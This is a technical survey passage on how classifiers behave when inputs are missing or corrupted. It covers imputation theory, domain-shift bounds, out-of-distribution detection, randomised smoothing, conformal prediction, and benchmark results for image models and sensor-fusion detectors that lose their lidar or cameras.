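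Le Morvan and colleagues proved that this problem disappears, in principle, when the attributes are continuous measurements. For almost any imputation function, a sufficiently flexible learner trained on the filled-in data approaches the best possible predictor as the data grow. The proof is geometric. If the software fills in each missing speed from the altitude, all the filled-in tracks lie on one curve in the plane of speed and altitude. Real tracks almost never fall exactly on that curve, so the learner can distinguish the filled-in ones and treat them differently. The main result is for predicting numbers, but they show that it also holds for two-class problems. The result does not cover attributes with only a few values, such as fast and slow, where the developer should add a flag that marks each blank.

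This guarantee is limited because it holds only as the data grow, and Le Morvan and colleagues also show that the function to be learned can be very complicated. Filling in a constant can turn a simple linear relationship into one with $2^d$ separate pieces for $d$ inputs. Filling in the best estimate of each missing value doesn't solve this, because the best predictor on the completed data then generally has sudden jumps, which are hard to learn.

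Good estimates of missing inputs are also not enough to make a classifier trained on complete data reliable. For example, a classifier might flag a pump as faulty when the pressure is too high or too low. If the pressure reading is missing and the software fills in the average, the classifier will label the pump healthy every time, even when it is faulty.

In their simulations, Le Morvan and colleagues got the best results by learning imputation (filling in missing values) and prediction together. *R-miss-tastic* (2019), a guide to missing-data methods, says that filling gaps with the mean is fine when data are plentiful, but that multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values, can do better when data are limited.

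For a safety-critical classifier, the simplest sound approach is probably to blank out attributes during training, flag the blanks, and measure the success rate on each pattern of blanks. The measurement matters because the theorem gives no success rate for a finite training set.

### When absence is informative

The ceiling of 70% assumes that the speed goes missing for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) defines by the chance of each pattern of missing values. Values are missing completely at random if that chance does not depend on the attributes, as with a loose cable. They are missing at random if it depends only on values that did arrive, as when a radar often loses the speed of aircraft whose recorded altitude is low. Otherwise they are missing not at random,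 as when a speed sensor fails at high speeds. In that last case, a missing speed suggests that the aircraft is fast, and the best classifier uses that information.

According to *Imputation for prediction* (2024), researchers generally assume that naturally occurring missing values are missing not at random, and most imputation methods are invalid for such data. The theorem of Le Morvan and colleagues covers this case as well as values missing at random and missing completely at random.

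A missing value can itself be informative. Suppose 90% of fighters and 2% of airliners send no transponder reply, and the two types are equally common. If the receiver works, an aircraft that sends no reply is a fighter 98% of the time, but if the receiver is broken, the lack of a reply is no evidence of either type. Now suppose the receiver is broken 10% of the time and the software passes on "no value" in both cases, as Nagy's sandbox did. A blank then means a fighter 89% of the time, so a classifier that relies on this attribute will label every blank a fighter, including every airliner that appears during an outage. If the software had distinguished the two kinds of blank, the classifier could have used the lack of a reply when the receiver worked, and relied on speed or rejected the input when it didn't.

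A model that learns from which attributes are missing can fail when the cause changes, even if the same attributes are missing. If speeds were missing from the training data mainly because fighters jammed the radar, the model learns to treat a missing speed as a sign of a fighter. A maintenance fault that blanks every speed will then make it classify airliners as fighters.

### A bound on error when the inputs change

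That fault is an example of a changed distribution. The best-known theoretical result on such changes comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns two-class problems and compares a source, where the labelled training data come from, with a target, where the classifier will work. For every classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the settings of one neural network,

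$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate on the target and $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the source. A developer can estimate $\epsilon_S(h)$ from ordinary test data.

The middle term, half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, measures how much the source and target inputs differ for this family of classifiers. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. If some pair disagrees on 1% of clear source images and 21% of foggy target images, the term is at least 0.20, and a source error of 2% gives a bound of at least 22%. A developer can estimate the term from unlabelled images because it depends only on how often classifiers disagree.

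The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on the source and target, so it is small if one classifier does well on both. Measuring it requires labels from the target, because it includes the error rate there. If the inputs stay the same but the correct labels all reverse, the middle term is zero and unlabelled data show no change, yet every classifier that is right on the source is wrong on the target, and $\lambda$ equals 1. Real changes are less extreme, but a hospital that adopts a new definition of pneumonia would also raise $\lambda$ while its X-rays stayed the same.

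The bound is too loose to yield a usable failure rate. When a developer estimates the middle term from $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each side, the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $d$ is now the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million images from each side and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance alone is 0.68. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that. A dead sensor defeats the bound in another way: a flexible family can separate inputs with and without the reading perfectly, so the middle term rises to about 1 and the bound permits any error rate at all.

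Ben-David and colleagues estimate the difference between source and target inputs by training a second model to tell them apart. If that model succeeds easily, test results on the source inputs may not apply to the target inputs. The check is easy to run, but the second model may succeed because of a harmless difference, such as a new camera's colour balance, and its failure does not rule out a change in how the inputs should be labelled.

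### When a monitor can learn to spot unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can bound the error on unfamiliar inputs, the alternative is to detect and reject those inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a training method given only ordinary inputs can learn to do this. They define the task as learnable if the method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

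Telling unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones is not learnable without some restriction on the combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar data that can occur. One reason is that the same image may be either ordinary or unfamiliar. The best decision then depends on how common each case is, which the training data don't show.

Even when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is not learnable in general. A monitor that rejects every input in the gaps between training examples may reject many ordinary inputs, while one that accepts them all may accept unfamiliar ones. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This condition holds for patterns of present and absent attributes. It also holds for digital images, but is no practical help there, because a small colour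 photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can take $256^{150{,}528}$ forms, far more than any training set could cover.

Detection becomes learnable when there is a clear gap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. The cactus is far from the cats and dogs, but a fox might not be. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found similar limits when they judged a detector by how often it ranks an ordinary input above an unfamiliar one, the measure Hendrycks and Gimpel used.

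In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture by Fang's group about when detection is learnable. They also showed that if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, compared with the 10% error of a monitor that accepts everything.

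They also relaxed the definition of success. In the relaxed version the method must still succeed eventually, but nobody has to be able to say in advance how many examples it will need. Several cases then become learnable:

| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable eventually? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs fill a region of limited size |
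| No overlap, and one group has a smooth density | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs fill a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and ordinary inputs fill a convex region | No, with two or more attributes | No |
| The same, and ordinary inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

In the method for the second row, the monitor accepts an input if it lies within the gap width of some training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ordinary ones as training examples accumulate. So a monitor can provably catch inputs nobody thought to list. But the developer must know the width of the gap. The required sample size is also unknown, which is a serious drawback for safety evidence because nobody can say when training has gone on long enough.

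A monitor that adjusts itself in use has a further limit. Developers may want it to reset its threshold as conditions drift, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that a worst case exists in which the monitor cannot tell a stream containing unfamiliar inputs from one where ordinary inputs have merely become more unusual. If it must keep false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs, and a share $\pi$ of the stream is unfamiliar, the largest share of unfamiliar inputs it can guarantee to catch is

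$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

relative to a monitor that had the right threshold from the start. With 5% for both, $\kappa$ is about 51%. Real streams may be easier, but a guarantee has to hold for the hard ones. Labelling a sample of recent inputs avoids the problem, at the cost of someone's time.

### Randomised smoothing

Some guarantees apply to one input at a time. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), protects against small changes to an image, including changes that an attacker chooses. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class under the noise, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the noise level. The answer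 then cannot change for any alteration of the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. The formula holds for any underlying model, and Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. On ImageNet in 2019, their smoothed classifiers gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

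The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. A photograph of a cactus gets a large radius if the model labels it "cat" under almost any noise. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers only because testers have the true labels, which the system lacks in service.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that certified accuracy drops sharply unless developers trained the model on noisy images, so a buyer cannot simply certify an off-the-shelf model. Randomized smoothing also estimates its probabilities by sampling, which according to *LipNeXt* (2026) takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance, typically under 0.1%, of certifying an answer that an attacker could change. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast the output of a billion-parameter network can change as the input changes.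 This gives certificates without sampling error, but they still cover only small alterations.

### Why a pixel guarantee does not cover fog or a dead sensor

Fog changes every pixel, and the changes add up. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 colour values. Shifting each value by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, produces a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.5, more than twice the radius of 0.64 in the example. A light fog that brightens every value by 50 levels produces a change with a norm of about 76, more than 100 times the radius, so the certificate for the clear image does not cover the foggy one.

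The software can compute a new certificate for the foggy image, but this only guarantees that further small changes will not alter the model's answer, which may be wrong. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) found in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* that these certificates also shrink. On small images with fog, frost, snow or changed brightness or contrast, the average certified radius of leading smoothed models fell by as much as 54%, with wrong answers counted as zero.

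Developers can certify a classifier against some larger changes if they can describe those changes mathematically. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations such as zoom blur by randomly varying the amount of blur instead of the individual pixels. The guarantee covers that type of blur up to a certain strength. Developers have to specify each transformation in advance, so the method provides stronger evidence for corruptions already on the test list.

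A dead sensor usually causes a large change in one attribute, so an $\ell_2$ guarantee is again unsuitable. Enumeration works better. With 17 attributes, the developer can run the classifier on an input 17 more times, leaving out a different attribute each time. If the answer never changes, no single missing attribute can alter it for that input. Checking every pair as well brings the total to 153 extra runs, which is little computation compared with smoothing. These checks don't cover false readings or show that the answer is correct.

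### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does address correctness, by letting the classifier return a set of classes instead of one. In its simplest form the developer sets aside $n$ labelled calibration inputs and gives each a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true class. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 95%, the developer puts the scores in ascending order and takes the 950th as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is

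$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set, $Y$ the true class and $\alpha$ the accepted miss rate, here 5%. It holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model simply produces larger sets. A set with one class is an answer, and the system can treat anything else as a rejection.

The 95% is an average over all inputs, including those that get more than one class. In a two-class problem where 80% of inputs get a single class and the rest get both, all the misses fall among the single answers, and the error rate there can be 6.25%. Reaching a very low error rate also needs a lot of calibration data. If the target is one miss in a million and there are fewer than 999,999 calibration inputs, every set must contain every class.

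The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new input and the calibration inputs were equally likely to arrive in any order. An unfamiliar input breaks this assumption. For example, a model that confidently labels a cactus "cat" may well return the set {cat}, and the 95% guarantee does not apply to that set.

Zaffran and colleagues proved that the average coverage guarantee still holds when missing attributes are imputed, whatever the reason they are missing, provided that the calibration data and the data in use have the same mix of gaps. Coverage can still be much lower for inputs with missing attributes. If speed is missing from 5% of inputs, coverage could be 70% on those inputs and 96.3% on the rest, and still average 95%. In their simulations, coverage fell more when the most important attribute was missing than when any other was, and it fell further when others were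 missing too.

One remedy is to blank the same input in the calibration data and recompute the threshold. In the radar example, when a track has no speed, the prediction set must include both classes every time to reach 95% coverage, so the system rejects every such track. That is the right response, because altitude alone allows at most 70% accuracy. The proof of coverage assumes that values are missing completely at random, which is often false in practice.

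Recent work has relaxed that condition. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases with similar gaps. Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, prove three levels of guarantee that hold whatever the cause of the gaps:

- The target coverage holds whenever a particular attribute is missing, averaged over the state of the others.
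- With a modified method, it holds for each exact pattern that appears in the calibration data.
- For other patterns it holds only approximately, and part of the possible shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of calibration inputs, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

The method was developed for predicting numbers, but the theory extends to classes. The first level of guarantee is close to what a buyer needs to know about a primary attribute, which is how often the prediction set will contain the right answer when the main sensor is unavailable. All three levels still assume that inputs go missing in service in the same way as they did in the calibration data.

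### What weighting can repair

If the mix of inputs changes but each kind of input keeps the same relation to its label, weighting the calibration inputs can restore the conformal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each calibration input a weight equal to the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in calibration. If 5% of calibration images are foggy but half of the images in use on the coast are, each foggy calibration image gets a weight of 10 and each clear one about 0.53.

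The method also gives a sensible result when there are too few calibration data. *JAWS* (2022) explains that the new input's own share of the total weight is assigned to an infinite score. If only 2 of 1,000 calibration images were foggy, a foggy image on the coast would have a 20% share. This exceeds the accepted 5% miss rate, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every class. In effect, the system would reject foggy images until someone collected more of them. If no calibration images were foggy, the ratio would be undefined and weighting could not help.

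Weighting also fails if the relation between inputs and labels changes, which is the part of Ben-David's bound that cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends weighting to such changes by combining the old calibration data with a sample from the new setting and giving each new example full weight.

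## Experiments with corrupted and missing inputs

Where theory gives no usable success rate, developers can corrupt test inputs and count the errors. Researchers have done this mostly with photographs, and more recently with the cameras and lidars of self-driving cars, where they can remove the main sensor altogether.

### How a corruption benchmark works

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of damage to ImageNet's test photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather and four digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Developers are not supposed to train on these types, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model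 performs on damage that was not in its training data.

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

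and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, written as a percentage.

Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog are 54%, 61%, 70%, 78% and 87%, and a newer model's are 38%, 45%, 54%, 62% and 71%. The sums are 350 and 270, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 270/350, or 77%. Its average error rate in fog is 54%.

A model can have a lower corruption error without being better at resisting damage to its inputs. If AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and the newer model 24%, fog adds 26.5 points to AlexNet's average error rate and 30 points to the newer model's. The newer model does better in fog only because it started with fewer errors on clean images. In the real scores, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7, but nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet came from higher accuracy on clean images.

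The error also varies widely around the average, depending on the type of corruption. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur, so a buyer whose cameras are behind dirty windows would learn little from the average of 76.7.

### Why ImageNet-C lost its force

Scores improved quickly. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reduced the mCE from 45.7 to 28.3 by training on images that another model had labelled. The general-purpose vision model in *DINOv3* (2025) reached 19.6.

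Some of this progress may reflect the models' training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. Training on such a collection exposes a model to blur, noise and compression, so its ImageNet-C score no longer measures how it copes with unfamiliar damage.

For a buyer concerned only about blur, a model that handles blur well is good enough, whether or not it learned to do so from blurred training images. But the score is then evidence only about blur, not about kinds of damage that nobody anticipated.

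### Damage that models had not seen

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. The distortions rebuild a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, redraw it in short vertical lines, shift parts of it sideways like a faulty video signal, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photographs ("stickers"), or brighten and darken alternate squares. Each distortion has five strengths. The classifier chooses among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guesses would be correct about 6% of the time.

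They tested 58 vision models, two vision-language models and 19 students. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. Here are some of the results, as percentages correct:

| | All six distortions | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best vision model | 67.5 | 70.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 65.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
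| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
| Best human observer | 55.2 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
| Average human observer | 47.0 | 71.0 | 29.1 |

A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at recognising distorted images. Here the best model beat the best student by 12 points, although students were still slightly better on mosaics and glitches.

The sticker results deserve some suspicion. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues think the models partly recognise the class from the remaining background, which is a secondary attribute in Nagy's terms. This works when boats appear on water, but could fail for a boat on a trailer.

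Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues measured the overlap on a scale where 0 means that the mistakes coincide no more often than chance, and 1 means that both get exactly the same images wrong. The overlap between models and people stayed below 0.5. This supports having a person check the model's answers, since the two are less likely to fail together.

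### Vision-language models on damaged images

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. Anyone can download these newer models, which have 4 to 30 billion parameters. The study applied 49 kinds of damage, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. The questions came from MMBench, where models depend heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, where they can often work out the answer without it.

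How bad an image looked to a person poorly predicted how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, mild frosted-glass blur by 8.1, and turning the picture upside down by 10.3. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from warping the image. Resampling is a particular worry because ordinary software does it whenever it resizes a picture.

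Mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than strong glass blur. A tester who checks only the strongest setting can therefore miss a serious failure.

Saxena and colleagues also compare each loss with what the image contributed in the first place:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on damaged images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy with no image}}$$

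If a model scores 88% with clean images, 57% with damaged ones and 40% with none, the damage has removed 31 of the 48 points that the images added, or 65%. A loss above 100% means that the model did better with no image than with a damaged one. This happened to one model on MMMU-Pro in two settings. The evidence is weak, because clean images gave that model only 7 points more than no images, or about 38 questions out of 532. Still, it is a reason to compare damaged inputs with blank ones before deciding which to give the model.

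A model that recognised damaged inputs could at least trigger a warning. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on 13,500 four-choice questions about the type and severity of damage in an image. The best model scored 61.9%, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for a majority vote among people. Identifying the damage is harder than noticing it, so these scores probably understate how well a model or a person could serve as a monitor.

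Detecting damage also helps only if the model then declines to answer. *Losing the Plot* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on damaged charts. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 45% under severe motion blur. The models kept answering, often wrongly, even when people could hardly read the charts. Most of the models in these tests are smaller or older than the best ones of late 2026, which may well lose less accuracy.

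### Removing the main sensor

Blur leaves every attribute present in some form. In Nagy's harder case, the primary attributes disappear and the classifier must rely on secondary ones. The closest test of this case comes from self-driving cars. Researchers mostly use nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The software must find the objects around the car, locate them and assign each to one of ten classes.

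The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. The score averages precision as the detector reports more of the objects present, then averages the results over the ten classes and four tolerances for position. An mAP of 70 therefore does not mean that the car finds 70% of pedestrians. Each class has equal weight, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians.

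*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors on inputs damaged in ten ways, each at three levels of severity. Detectors were scored on a measure that combines mAP with errors in position, speed and other properties. Averaged over all ten types of damage, they kept between 80% and 87% of their scores on clean inputs. They clearly relied mainly on the lidar. Dropping camera frames at random did little harm to most of them, but reducing the lidar's 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4 left them with 63–79% of their clean scores.

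MultiCorrupt never removes the lidar completely, but other experiments do. The table gives their mAP results. The results for CMT come from *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), those for MoME from *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and those for BEVFusion and Grace-BEV from *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026).

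| Detector | Sensors removed in training? | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | No | 69.1 | 0.0 | 48.7 |
| CMT | Yes | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| BEVFusion | No | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion | Yes | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Grace-BEV, a redesigned BEVFusion | Yes | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MoME | Yes | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

When the lidar fails, BEVFusion and the first version of CMT score essentially zero, even though six cameras still work and a detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on cameras alone scores 32.6. Each of the two failing detectors combines camera and lidar data in a single network that was never trained to work without lidar, so the cameras provide no redundancy.

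Zhang and colleagues explain how this happens in BEVFusion. The software turns the camera data and the lidar data into separate maps of features seen from above, then joins the two maps. When the lidar map is empty, the joined map is unlike anything in the training data, and later layers can no longer use the camera's part of it.

### Training with sensors removed

The obvious remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. CMT and Grace-BEV train with both sensors on half of the examples, only the cameras on a quarter and only the lidar on a quarter. This raised CMT's score without lidar from 0 to 38.3 and slightly raised its score with both sensors.

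Training BEVFusion with the same scheme lowered its score with both sensors by almost 11 points. It also performed worse without cameras, even though the training had included that condition. Zhang and colleagues trained this version themselves as a comparison for their own design, and a better-tuned run might have lost less. Even so, developers can't assume that removing sensors in training is harmless.

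Grace-BEV avoids the loss by changing both the network and the order of training. The network builds two versions of the camera map, one that uses lidar measurements to judge distance and one that doesn't. A small component sets the balance between the two from the state of the lidar data, and another adjusts how much the camera and lidar features contribute at each point. Training has three stages:

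1. The camera pathway learns to work without any lidar.
2. The developers freeze the sensor pathways and train only the new components, with sensors removed at random.
3. They train everything together at a very low learning rate, again with sensors removed.

The order of the stages matters a great deal. Without the first stage, the score was 23.4 with both sensors and 2.1 without lidar. The new components add only 1.2 million parameters to about 41 million, and hardly any delay.

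None of this training can replace the information that the lidar supplied. The score of a detector trained on cameras alone is a rough guide to what is achievable without it. In *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024), a camera-only version of CMT scores 40.6, slightly more than the combined version scores with its lidar off (38.3). The study's new method reaches 42.5. Grace-BEV scores 32.8, almost the same as its camera-only detector (32.6).

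So if the lidar fails completely, a developer could do about as well by switching to a separate camera-only detector, which would also be easier to test. The combined designs are more useful when the lidar is only partly damaged. With four beams left, Grace-BEV scores 46.9, about 14 points more than the camera-only detector.

Even in the best of these results, the detector loses much of its mAP. MoME keeps 60% without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports keeping 67% and describes this as "preserving essential safety margins". The experiment doesn't support that description, because it didn't measure how many dangerous objects the detector missed or whether a car could still stop safely.

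The same kind of experiment would suit Nagy's mission planner, or a medical classifier that uses a table of test results. The developer would blank all the fields that one data link or laboratory supplies, because those fields tend to go missing together, and compare the full model's performance with that of a smaller model trained only on the remaining fields. If the smaller model does better, the full model is failing to use information it still has, and more training could help. If the two do equally badly, the remaining fields may not contain enough information.

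### Trained-for damage and new damage

Training a classifier on a known type of damage usually improves its performance on that damage. To check that their distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues trained one vision model on 336,000 images with the six LAION-C distortions. The model's average score on these distortions rose from 57% to 88%, and its score on the strongest vertical-line distortion rose from 19% to 90%. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

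Such gains often don't carry over to other types of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur was not enough for models to handle other types. Li and colleagues point to later work on training methods that seemed to make models robust in general, but worked well only because their changes to training images resembled the damage in ImageNet-C.

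Zhang and colleagues found a striking example with sensors. They trained Grace-BEV with five different mixes of sensor loss, always removing one sensor from half of the examples. Here are the results for the even mix and the two extremes:

| Sensor removed in training | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| Each equally often | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
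| Lidar only | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The three models score almost identically with both sensors, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. But the first is nearly useless without lidar, and the third scores 34.8 without cameras, far below the 56.2 of the original BEVFusion, which was not trained for sensor failure. Training a detector to handle one failure may therefore make it worse at handling another.

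Other faults lie somewhere between familiar and new. Park and colleagues trained MoME only on the complete loss of a sensor and then tested it on partial faults. SparseFusion, a detector with almost the same clean score but no special provision for sensor loss, gives a useful comparison:

| Fault | MoME | SparseFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Lidar sees only 120 of 360 degrees | 50.6 | 24.0 |
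| Lidar has 4 of 32 beams | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| Lidar points on objects removed with 50% probability | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Mud on the camera lenses | 65.6 | 67.2 |

MoME's advantage shrinks as the fault becomes less like the loss of a whole sensor. A lidar with a 120-degree view is equivalent to a missing lidar for two-thirds of the car's surroundings. With mud on a lens, which is quite unlike losing a sensor, MoME does slightly worse than SparseFusion.

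A similar pattern appears within MoME, where a component called a router selects the cameras, the lidar or both for each possible object. When the lidar is missing, the router selects only the cameras for 92% of objects. In simulated fog and snow, it selects both sensors for 95–99% of objects, much as it does in clear conditions. This may be the right selection, since MoME scores well in that weather, but it shows that the router is not a general detector of damaged inputs.

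### Synthetic damage and real faults

These benchmarks measure what happens when an input is damaged in a certain way, but not how often such damage occurs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of simulated snow, BEVFusion scores 59.4, 48.8, 28.1, 7.0 and 0.5 at the five severities. The average is 28.8, but the score in a real town depends on how often each severity occurs there.

Corruption levels are easier to relate to real conditions when they are defined in physical units. MultiCorrupt defines its three levels of fog as visibility of about 300, 150 and 50 metres. A buyer can compare these distances with local weather records, but not a label such as "severity 3".

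Tests of sensor failure have the same problem. *ModalPatch* (2026) tests detectors when each sensor's data disappear 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The researchers chose these rates. They also made the camera and lidar fail independently, so at the 10% rate both are missing only 1% of the time. A common-cause failure, such as the loss of a shared power supply, could make both disappear together far more often.

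Real faults can also look different from simulated ones. Most of these experiments simulate a lost camera with a black image and a lost lidar with an empty set of points. A real camera might instead freeze on its last image, which looks normal. Beemelmanns and colleagues' results suggest that frozen inputs are harder for detectors to handle than blank ones. When they froze camera and lidar frames at random, detectors kept 74–79% of their scores on clean data, compared with 84–99% when camera frames went missing.

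Few experiments compare simulated damage with real damage. *DepthFusion* (2025) comes close by removing the few points that a lidar returns from beyond 40 metres. This lowered one detector's mAP from 33.6 to 31.2 and BEVFusion's from 20.4 to 16.9. But the result mainly shows that those points contributed little to detection. It doesn't test whether deleting points realistically imitates a faulty lidar.

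Another comparison is possible because nuScenes contains real rain and real night driving. Park and colleagues report scores for those scenes, and Zhang and colleagues simulated rain and darkness. For BEVFusion, the results are very different:

| | Real scenes | Simulated, mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes, undamaged | 68.5 | 66.9 |
| Rain | 69.9 | 65.5 to 37.4 |
| Night | 42.8 | 63.7 to 62.1 |

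Real rain did not lower the score, but even the mildest simulated rain did. Real night scenes lowered it by about 26 points, and the darkest simulation by only 5. Most of the drop in the real night scenes must have a cause other than darkness, such as different roads, different traffic or too few examples of some classes. CenterPoint, a detector that uses only lidar and so doesn't need light, also scores far lower in those scenes, at 35.4 compared with 56.2 overall. The larger drop in real scenes therefore doesn't show that the simulated nights are not dark enough.

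Tests on altered daytime images can't establish how well a car will detect objects at night, because simulated darkness changes the images but keeps the same streets and traffic, while a real night changes all three at once. To separate the effects, a tester could record the same roads by day and by night and compare the scores for each class of object.

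## Experiments with classifiers that reject doubtful inputs

A classifier that makes errors on damaged inputs is less dangerous if a monitor withholds most of the wrong answers. Researchers have tested many such monitors, most of which rely on one of four signals: the classifier's confidence, the input's distance from the training data, disagreement among several models, or a change in the statistics of recent inputs.

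### Confidence thresholds

The simplest monitor rejects an input when the probability of the top class falls below a threshold. Suppose a classifier's answers to 1,000 inputs break down as follows (the figures are invented):

| Probability of the chosen class | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 560 | 5 |
| 90–99% | 210 | 15 |
| 80–90% | 80 | 20 |
| 60–80% | 40 | 25 |
| Below 60% | 20 | 25 |

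Raising the threshold step by step gives these results:

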